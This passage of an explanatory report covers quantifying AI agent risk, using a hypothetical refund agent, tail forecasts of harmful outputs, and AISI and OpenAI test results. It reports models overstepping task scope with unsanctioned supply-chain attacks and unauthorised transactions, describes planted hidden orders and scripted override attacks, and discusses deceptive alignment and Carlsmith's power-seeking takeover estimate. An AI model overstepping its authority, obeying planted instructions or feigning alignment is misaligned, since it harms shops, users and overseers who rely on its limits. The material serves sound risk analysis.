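which is a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this shape for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and read off the scores that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach.

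The line yields forecasts of three quantities. One is the elicitation probability of the worst query in the deployment. Another is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, say 50%, so that they produce the behaviour routinely. The last is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many uses. "Risk" here means only probability, not severity.

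The main experiments tested whether models in Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families would give out harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. Their baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, without treating the extreme ones differently. They report errors as powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

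| Forecast | Typical error of the tail method | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The average error, a factor of 50, is large, but the errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten of the worst query's true probability 72% of the time, so some of their other forecasts missed by far more. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

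Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of phrasing the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for a telling keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in three out of four cases. The method also worked when the queries were not attacks. The researchers gave a model many different instructions for its role, such as medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it would be to pick a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They note that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

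The method appeals to a shop or a developer mainly because it can warn them before the first failure, which the 3/*n* bound can't do. But Jones and colleagues never tested it on a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the test, and going from 300 tests to 10 million daily uses is an increase of more than 30,000 times. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but checking it at that scale would be expensive. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas a shop that tests its agent on this year's planted orders can't be sure that next year's orders will be similar.

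### A rate belongs to its test

On 28 September 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra was working on a security task, and the targets were outside the task's scope.

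The 29.2% attack rate for Astra comes from a test by AISI and can't be taken as the rate in actual use, even for cybersecurity work. AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off the classifiers, separate programs meant to block such activity. The model could not reach any real system. When it asked for permission, as it often did, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. According to AISI, the test's main limitation is that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

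The wording of the task can change the rate more than the choice of model does. OpenAI reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. After AISI reworded the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The 12% and the 29.2% are both rates of out-of-scope attacks by Astra in AISI simulations, but the percentages alone don't show whether the tasks, the model version or the definition of an attack changed between them.

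Like the rates themselves, comparisons between models can change from one test to another, even when the tests concern closely related failures. Astra attacked over four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in one test, but OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security problems and planted a tempting shortcut, an attack on a service that was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, since the test covered only two planted services during unusually difficult tasks.

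Tests in office software are closer to the refund agent's situation. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unauthorised transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol made one in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%, so the policy removed most of the difference between the models. Users get the policy by default, so the lower rates are a better starting point for estimating what they will experience. These rates probably still overstate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes.

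A model's success rate depends on the test conditions, even when it succeeds every time. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Other conditions may have held the models back, since AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the results.

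Testers can narrow the gap between test and use by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,218 internal coding tasks. The tasks were real, but the tool responses were simulated. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI still treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use, because outside customers give the model different work. For the refund agent, testers could similarly replay last month's conversations with the payments disconnected. That would give a good estimate for ordinary mistakes, such as adding the postage twice, but a poor one for hidden instructions if none of those conversations contained any.

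### Probability without a frequency

Some failure modes have no record of past cases to count. Nobody can look up how often hidden instructions will reach the agent next year, or how often a kind of system that doesn't exist yet will escape its operators' control. A probability given for such an event is a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. A probability of 10% means roughly that the person would consider nine-to-one odds fair in a bet on the event.

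Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imaginary ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then assign probabilities to possible frequencies. The shop might be 80% confident that the agent overpays in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and 95% confident that it does so in fewer than one in 1,000. These estimates are more informative than a single number because they show how much the shop would learn from further tests.

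Degrees of belief are subjective, but they have to obey the rules of probability, and they should change with evidence. Suppose the shop's owner thinks there is an even chance that the retraining worked perfectly, and otherwise expects the agent to obey 1% of planted orders. An agent with that weakness would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If the agent passes them all, Bayes' rule says the owner's belief in the weakness should drop from 50% to about 5%. An engineer who began 90% sure that the weakness had survived should still believe in it at about 31%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same tests. After another 300 clean tests, the engineer's figure falls to about 2%, and the two nearly agree.

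No such run of tests is available for events that happen only once. We can still check whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This requires a long record of her estimates on questions with known answers, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on elections or oil prices may not be on a new technology.

The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate than the rate at which a bearing wears out, because an attacker can react to what the defender does. Louis Anthony Cox made this argument against the methods of US counterterrorism agencies in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). If a defender judges an attack on some target improbable and leaves the target unguarded, the attacker has a new reason to choose it, and the defender's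 estimate may become too low as a result.

The same could happen to the shop. Its figure of one planted order in 1,000 conversations may hold for months, until somebody posts a working message in a forum for bargain hunters. If one conversation in 20 then contains a planted order, the agent overpays in one conversation in 200, fifty times as often as before, although the agent hasn't changed. Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of automated attacks in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. If one attack in 10,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who scripts 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A person with a new idea might do much better, because the 99.99% covers only OpenAI's automated attacks, and OpenAI had also used an automated attacker to train the model's resistance.

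This objection defeats any claim that attacks have a fixed frequency. It is weaker against degrees of belief, which can take the attacker's motives and likely reactions into account. The shop has good reason to think that an agent with a $100 limit will attract fewer skilled attackers than one with a $100,000 limit, even if it can't say how many fewer. It should state separately how often a specified set of attacks succeeds against the agent, which a tester can measure, and how often anyone will try, which is a judgement that will soon be out of date. It should not multiply the measured rate by a guess and report the product as a measurement. Where there is no basis even for a judgement, the decision has to rest on something other than a probability.

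### Vivid stories and long chains

People who estimate probabilities by judgement make some predictable mistakes. Two of them arise when someone breaks an event into parts, and they skew the estimate in opposite directions.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because the added detail also has to be true. In symbols, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

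Misunderstanding the question explains some of the effect, but not all of it. Some critics think that participants merely took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. But Tversky and Kahneman had tried a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half still gave the wrong answer.

Professional forecasters made the mistake too. In 1982 the researchers asked 115 of them about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

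Many descriptions of AI risk are stories, so they invite the same error. "An attacker hides an order in white text in a complaint about a lamp, and the agent pays $900" may seem more likely to the shop's owner than "the agent pays out too much". Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduced this error. When they asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The owner could picture 10,000 conversations and ask how many end in any overpayment, and how many of those involve white text and a lamp.

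The opposite mistake, which has a smaller literature and a less settled name, is to divide an event into many steps, assign each a cautious probability and multiply them to get a result near zero. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His prime example was an August 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about even odds at each stage, and so roughly a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

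Yudkowsky traced the error to several habits. People forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above the initial estimate. People also avoid numbers close to 100%, even for steps that are nearly certain. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the whole sequence has a probability of about 74%, but an estimator who cautiously puts each step at 80% gets 26%. Finally, people forget that an event may happen without some of the steps.

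One nomination can't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, because events with a probability of 2% do happen. Silver later conceded that the figure hadn't come from a statistical model and that he had been acting like a pundit. The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy is also easy to abuse. An outcome that really requires six doubtful steps is improbable, but anyone who dislikes the estimate can still complain about the number of steps. The complaint is sound only if the critic can identify a step whose probability is too low or a route that the list leaves out.

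When dividing an event into parts, it helps to notice whether they are alternative causes or successive steps. The car mechanics and others in the fault-tree experiment were judging alternative causes, whose probabilities add up, and a cause seemed more important to them when the researchers split it in two. Silver was judging successive steps, whose probabilities multiply. To catch either mistake, an analyst can estimate the whole event directly as well as through its parts. If the two results are far apart, at least one needs another look.

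### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate a large AI risk by breaking it into parts is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. This has never happened, so Carlsmith had no past frequency to use. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a subjective probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

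| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| 2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to use them | 80% |
| 3. Making such systems safe from unwanted power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that look useful | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with damage above a trillion dollars | 65% |
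| 5. The problem grows until people have lost control permanently | 40% |
| 6. That loss is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Because his probabilities are conditional, he avoids the first of the habits that Yudkowsky criticised, but it is debatable whether he avoids the others. His two figures of 40% could reflect sober judgement or a reluctance to commit himself, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

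Open Philanthropy paid philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. Their overall estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than 75%, the latter from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With a spread that wide, the 5% can't credibly be presented as a measurement and is nearly useless as a summary of expert opinion.

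The disagreement is easier to address than the totals suggest, because reviewers can compare their estimates for each of the six premises. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so anyone whose total exceeds 75% must give every premise more than 75%. Soares's total did, so he had to differ from Carlsmith on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5, most sharply on 3 and 5. Six premises at 10% each multiply to one in a million, so a reviewer with a total below that must have put at least one premise below 10%, compared with Carlsmith's lowest figure of 40%. Each reviewer can then say which premises they disagree on and why. Instead of debating how worried they are, they can debate a specific question, such as how hard it is to train a capable system that stays within its authority.

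The breakdown also shows which premises new evidence bears on. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That bears on the first premise, although it covers only one field of work. AISI's simulated attacks have some bearing on the third, since they show a model overstepping its task after its developer had worked to prevent this. But a supply-chain attack in pursuit of a test score is very different from a bid for power. Neither result is much evidence about the fifth premise, whether people could still regain control once things had gone badly wrong. Raising the probability of that premise alone from 40% to 80% would double Carlsmith's total.

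## From a failure to a harm

Suppose tests show that the refund agent requests a refund it shouldn't in 2 of every 1,000 conversations. The shop still doesn't know what these failures will cost, because a clerk may reject the request, the bank may reverse the transfer, and the sum may be $5 or $5,000. The shop can test each step from a wrong request to a loss. That path is shorter than the one in Carlsmith's estimate, where he had to judge most of the steps without any way to test them.

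### Failure rate, chance of harm and severity

Take a single conversation. Let *F* be the event that the agent fails in a particular way, *H* the event that this failure does harm after every safeguard has acted, and *S* the size of the harm in dollars. The loss *L* equals *S* if both *F* and *H* happen, and zero otherwise. Its average is the probability that both happen, multiplied by the average size of the harm when they do:

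E[L] = P(F and H) × E[S | F and H]

The vertical bar means "given". By the definition of conditional probability, P(F and H) equals P(F) × P(H | F), so

expected loss per use = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F and H]

In words, this is the failure rate, times the chance that a failure does harm, times the average severity of that harm.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) bases its analysis of automation on this identity. It assumes that harm comes only through failure, and that giving a system more autonomy changes the chance of harm but not the failure rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint that proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, drops the assumption about the failure rate. In its method, each factor depends on the whole configured system, including the model's prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, and harm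 without failure is treated separately.

Srivastava says that nobody has validated any part of his method empirically, and he lists seven hypotheses for others to test. The identity needs no experiment because it follows from the definitions, but nobody has yet tested whether people who use it make better decisions.

Each factor needs its own evidence.

| Factor | Evidence | For the refund agent |
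|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, P(F) | Tests or logs from a stated mix of uses | Replays of real conversations, and a log of every wrong request, including those that clerks caught |
| Chance of harm, P(H \| F) | Tests that force the failure and record what the safeguards do | Wrong requests that a tester sends straight to the clerks and the payment software |
| Average severity, E[S \| F and H] | Records of actual consequences | Money that the shop never recovered |

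A shop that records only its losses can't separate the failure rate from the chance that a failure causes harm. One loss a day could come from a single failure that nobody caught, or from 20 failures of which clerks caught 19. In the second case the shop relies heavily on its clerks and may not know it, so it may think it safe to let the agent pay directly. Srivastava and Sah therefore ask for logs of near misses, failures that somebody stopped in time. They mention aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example.

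The analyst also has to decide where harm begins. If the bank reverses a $900 transfer the next day, the analyst can call that no harm, or a small harm because a clerk spent ten minutes on it. Either choice works, as long as the analyst doesn't count the reversal twice by lowering both the chance of harm and the average severity.

### One failure rate, two deployments

Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now handles 10,000 conversations a day. In one deployment, staff approve every payment, while in the other the agent pays directly. All the figures here are invented.

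| | Staff approve payments | Agent pays directly |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Failures a day | 20 | 20 |
| Share of failures that cause a loss | 5% | 90% |
| Losses a day | 1 | 18 |
| Average loss | $40 | $400 |
| Expected loss a day | $40 | $7,200 |

The failure mode and its rate are the same in both columns, but the expected loss is 180 times as large when the agent pays directly. Losses are 18 times as frequent, and they are ten times as large on average because a clerk is more likely to question a $900 refund for a lamp than a $40 one. A test of the agent alone would give the same result for both deployments.

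Some safeguards instead raise the average loss per harmful failure. In one of Srivastava's invented comparisons, a system fails in 4% of sessions, and an independent limit check cuts the share of failures that do harm from 80% to 1%. The average harm rises from 60 to 70 units of currency because the few failures that get past the check are larger. The expected loss still falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units per session, so a manager who tracked only the average size of incidents would wrongly think the check had made things worse.

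The expected loss also differs from the loss that the agent adds. If clerks working without the agent used to lose $60 a day on mistaken refunds, the deployment with staff approval saves the shop $20 a day.

The equal failure rates in the table are an assumption, and real rates might differ. Once people learn that one shop's agent pays without asking anyone, they have more reason to send it planted orders. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge a similar problem in their main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. The firm's heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing, in which case it raised the failure rate as well as the chance of harm.

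A more basic problem with their Knight Capital calculation is that it treats the loss from one release as an average over many releases. They set the $440 million loss equal to the failure probability times 0.9 times an estimated maximum loss of $500 million, and conclude that the release had about a 98% chance of failing. But a release with a 1% chance of failing could have caused the same loss.

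Halving any one of the three factors halves the expected loss. When the agent pays directly, the shop would save $3,600 a day by halving the failure rate, and the same by halving the share of failures that become losses. It should start with whichever is cheaper. Srivastava and Sah go further and conclude that owners of highly automated systems should shift money from improving the model to safeguards around it. This doesn't follow from their formula, because a high chance of harm also makes preventing failures more valuable. Each prevented failure saves an average of $360 when the agent pays directly, but $2 when staff approve payments. Their advice is still reasonable where a system has almost no safeguards, since the first ones are probably cheap and effective.

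In Srivastava and Sah's example, a lender makes 1,000 loan decisions a month, 3% of them go wrong, and each failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average. Human review cuts the share of failures that do harm from 85% to 15%, which lowers the expected loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000 a month. If the reviewers cost $100,000, the lender still saves $950,000. All these figures, including the reviewers' success rate, were chosen to illustrate the calculation, so they aren't evidence of how well human review works.

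### Testing what happens after a failure

To find the chance of harm, a tester can send forbidden requests straight to the payment software and count how many go through, without waiting for the agent to fail.

Srivastava illustrates this with an invented refund agent. In its first tests, 3 of 20 planted notes made the agent request a refund above its limit. The testers then forced 25 such requests, and no payment went through. But with only 25 trials, the upper bound on the rate of such payments was 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the testers had set beforehand. (The bound is slightly higher than the rule of three would give because Srivastava uses two-sided intervals.) The developers added an independent authorisation check, and none of 60 forced requests got past it, which lowered the upper bound to 6.0%. Planted notes still led the agent to make forbidden requests, so the repair had not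 removed the failure mode.

Small tests can also make a safeguard look more effective than the evidence warrants. In another of Srivastava's invented cases, 12 of 40 forced failures do harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 does harm with it, so the measured chance of harm falls by 96%. He would credit the safeguard with only a 59% reduction, because he compares the highest plausible rate with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it.

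People are harder to test than payment software. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four things that determine whether operators step in before a malfunction becomes an accident: how long the output takes to have its effect, whether the operators can see the problem, how much attention they pay, and whether they can correct it. An approval step gives the shop's clerks time to step in, but it doesn't make them attentive. If 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations lead to a refund request, the 20 bad requests are 1% of those the clerks review. A clerk who has just approved 99 sound requests may no longer be reading them.

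Srivastava would therefore give human review no credit until someone has tested it with planted errors at a normal workload. He would also count the valid requests that a reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every error. The shop would have to measure the 5% in the table this way, and measure it again as the clerks get used to the agent.

Monitoring also stops fewer failures than it detects. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay directly but installs a monitor that detects 90% of bad payments. Staff respond in time to 80% of the alarms, and their attempt to freeze the payment works 80% of the time. The shop then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, of the failures. The expected loss falls from $7,200 a day to about $3,050, rather than the $720 one might expect from the detection rate alone. This calculation, which follows a model in Srivastava's paper, assumes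 that a stopped failure costs nothing and that the monitor is as good at catching harmful failures as harmless ones. If it mostly catches harmless ones, the remaining loss is larger.

### Severity, exposure and vulnerability

The dollar figure for severity leaves out a harm's reach (how many people it affects), its duration and its reversibility, which Srivastava's method also records. A $900 overpayment affects one shop, and the bank may reverse it. If the agent reveals a customer's home address, the harm also reaches only one person, but nobody can make the recipient forget it. Wrong amounts in the accounts may be easy to correct on the first day but very hard after a month, when other people have relied on them.

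Srivastava classes a severe or irreversible harm as high-consequence, however good the safeguards are. A strong safeguard lowers the remaining risk, but the classification determines how much evidence the shop needs that the safeguard works. He also refuses to put a price on lost privacy or dignity and add it to the refunds. The identity above therefore covers only harms measurable on a numerical scale. For the others, an analyst can estimate the probability that a harm reaches a given level, such as disclosing one customer's address or every customer's.

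The worst case is especially hard to estimate because it depends on which safeguards the analyst assumes will hold. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. If it malfunctions but the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup fails too, the plant may lose its core, and if the containment also fails, millions of people may suffer. They suggest imagining a human adversary who takes control of the component and does as much damage as possible, though they expect almost all real accidents to do far less. An adversary who controlled the refund agent could take $1 million in 10,000 payments despite a cap of $100 per payment, so the shop needs a daily cap as well.

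The number of people or assets within a failure's reach is their exposure. How easily they come to harm is their vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, combine both with the hazard in a risk equation:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common a hazard is. Like Kaplan and Garrick's equation about the ocean, this equation isn't meant for calculation, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. It is useful because it suggests different kinds of remedy. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, the owner of a chemical plant can choose less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from where people live (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The refund shop can likewise screen out planted orders, let the agent make payments in fewer conversations, or have a clerk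 check the payments.

These factors don't match the three in the identity one for one. Having a clerk check the payments lowers both the chance of harm and the average loss, while exposure mainly affects the number of uses, which a per-use figure leaves out. The agent costs the shop 72 cents a conversation when it pays directly and 0.4 cents when staff approve. At those rates, 55 conversations a day with direct payment cost about as much as 10,000 with approval. A small trial therefore limits the total loss effectively, but it doesn't lower the risk to each person in it. If the agent is prone to revealing addresses, each of its 55 daily customers runs the same risk as they would if it served thousands.

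Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their equation by dividing by the ability to cope, such as the bank's ability to reverse a transfer. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might have no ability to cope, and the equation would give an unlimited risk. This is one argument for strict rules in such cases.

### Measuring severity apart from frequency

Most tests of AI agents report how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that such a score treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. They use separate scores for compliance and harm. The compliance score is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of the listed constraints, such as "charge the correct amount". The harm score is the average severity over only the tasks in which the agent broke a constraint, so an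 agent can't improve it just by breaking constraints in fewer tasks.

The study tested 15 models, partly on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. The newest models broke far fewer constraints than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a single safety score by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. They partly avoid this problem by also publishing frequency and severity separately. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, since averaging it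 with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe.

Their severity measure is a category that another language model assigns after reading the record of the task, rather than an amount of loss. The highest category has only four times the weight of the lowest, while in the refund calculation the average loss alone differed by a factor of ten.

They also don't measure the chance that a violation does harm, because the simulation contains no clerk or bank that might stop a wrong refund. The NHS study of prescription reviews didn't measure this chance either. Rabanser and colleagues do discuss it in their recommendations. They say that an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right but fails unpredictably on the others may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. They conclude that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

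### When safeguards fail together

Most safety-critical systems have several safeguards, so that a failure does harm only if all of them miss it. Suppose a planted order has to get past three, and each one fails once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. But the general formula is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed)

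and the billion depends on the last two factors being 1 in 1,000 even after the earlier safeguards have failed. If whatever defeats one always defeats the others, both factors are 1, and the three together fail once in 1,000 times. That is a million times as often, and no better than having one safeguard. From the individual failure rates alone, all we know is that the joint rate lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 1,000. Srivastava uses this range unless someone has shown that the safeguards are independent.

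Even a small overlap makes the estimate far too low. If one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, which is 100,000 times as often as if they failed independently.

Three safeguards give much less protection if one mistake can defeat them all. The shop might filter incoming messages with the same language model that runs the agent, train the agent to ignore planted orders, and have a clerk read the agent's summary of each case. All three depend on the model understanding the message correctly. A payment cap, a clerk who sees the customer's original message, and a daily limit at the bank are less likely to fail together. They still could if one manager raised both limits for the Christmas sales and told the clerks to hurry.

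The shop can't check the one-in-a-billion figure by testing the whole system, because by the rule of three it would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. But it can test the later safeguards on the cases that got past the earlier ones. If a clerk normally misses one bad request in 1,000, but misses half of those that fooled the filter, she halves the number of losses rather than cutting it by a factor of 1,000.

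In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods of designing and training AI systems so that they don't cause harm. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai took seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged whether each condition threatens each technique. They based these judgments on how the techniques work and on published research, and didn't measure any probabilities. They call the conditions "failure modes", though in this report's terms they are closer to causes.

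Three of the techniques fit easily into the usual way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. In a variant, another AI system gives the ratings according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that the same five conditions threaten all three:

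- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing one.
- A model that behaves well in training generalises in dangerous ways to new situations.

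Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable for the foreseeable future, so competing companies may not build them.

This analysis suggests that developers who rely only on the three easy techniques have less protection than they might expect from three techniques, but it doesn't show how much less. Its yes-or-no judgements treat a condition under which two techniques each rarely fail the same as one that always defeats both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say they covered only a sample of techniques and conditions. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. For example, in iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems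 and then trains a stronger system on the results. This technique is listed in the table as not threatened by early deception, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the systems working on the smaller tasks may be prone to deceive.

Their advice on research priorities depends less on these details. They argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses is often more valuable than a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 1% of the time. A second safeguard that also fails 1% of the time, but always on the same occasions, adds no protection. If the second safeguard instead fails 10% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together only 0.1% of the time.

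### Harm without a failure

The three-factor identity covers only the losses that failures cause. The agent doesn't fail when it pays the customer who claims $100 on each of fifty fictitious orders, because the shop's careless policy allows those payments. If this happened once a week, the shop would lose about $714 a day, nearly 18 times its expected loss from failures when staff approve payments. Staff approval wouldn't prevent these losses, because every claim satisfies the policy the staff are checking.

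Srivastava gives such losses their own formulas. For harm from intended behaviour, where *N* is the event that correct behaviour does harm, the expected loss is

P(N) × E[S | N]

and for misuse it is

P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × E[S | success]

Neither contains a failure rate. The fictitious orders are misuse. A policy that rejects any claim without a photograph would be an example of harm from intended behaviour. The agent applies it perfectly, and customers without a camera lose their money. This harm won't appear in an error log, so someone would have to ask the customers whose claims the shop rejected. The $900 hidden instruction is both misuse and a failure, and an analyst who enters it under both headings has to be careful not to count it twice.

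In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents in an AI incident database. AI agents were not yet in wide use, and the database contains only reported incidents, so this share is a poor guide to how common misuse is now.

Khlaaf gives an example of why safety needs its own requirements. A developer of self-driving cars may require a car to move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A car that always does this meets the requirement, even if it forces other drivers to brake hard. Khlaaf therefore has a separate safety requirement, which forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

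The engineer Nancy Leveson took this idea further in her 2004 accident model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). According to Srivastava and Sah, the model attributes accidents to inadequate control over a whole system rather than to isolated component failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly warn that analysts who look only at failure modes miss feedback loops and indirect causes such as pressure to save time. In the shop, for example, the agent might clear complaints so quickly that the manager halves the number of clerks. The remaining clerks meet their new targets by approving requests faster, and customers tell their friends how easy it is to get a refund. The shop loses more money every month even though the agent, the clerks and the manager have all done what it required of them.

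No shop wants to pay for fictitious orders, so these could also be called failures. If "do no harm" is one of the requirements, every harm is a failure by definition. But an analyst who goes through the agent's functions can't test a requirement that general. The shop would need a specific one, such as that the agent match every claim to a delivery record. Paying for a fictitious order would then be a failure with a describable mode, and it could have its own row in the FMEA. However, somebody would have to notice the harm before writing that requirement, and an analyst who began with the agent's existing requirements would have no reason to look for it.

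## Ranking failure modes and adding them up

The shop's FMEA worksheet may list dozens of failure modes, too many to fix this month, so the shop has to decide which to fix first and whether the agent is safe enough to run in the meantime. Engineers can combine likelihood and severity in several ways. Most give an order for the fixes, but few give a meaningful total.

### Criticality numbers

Under the US Department of Defense's 1980 standard, an engineer can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode of a part:

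C = β × α × λ × t

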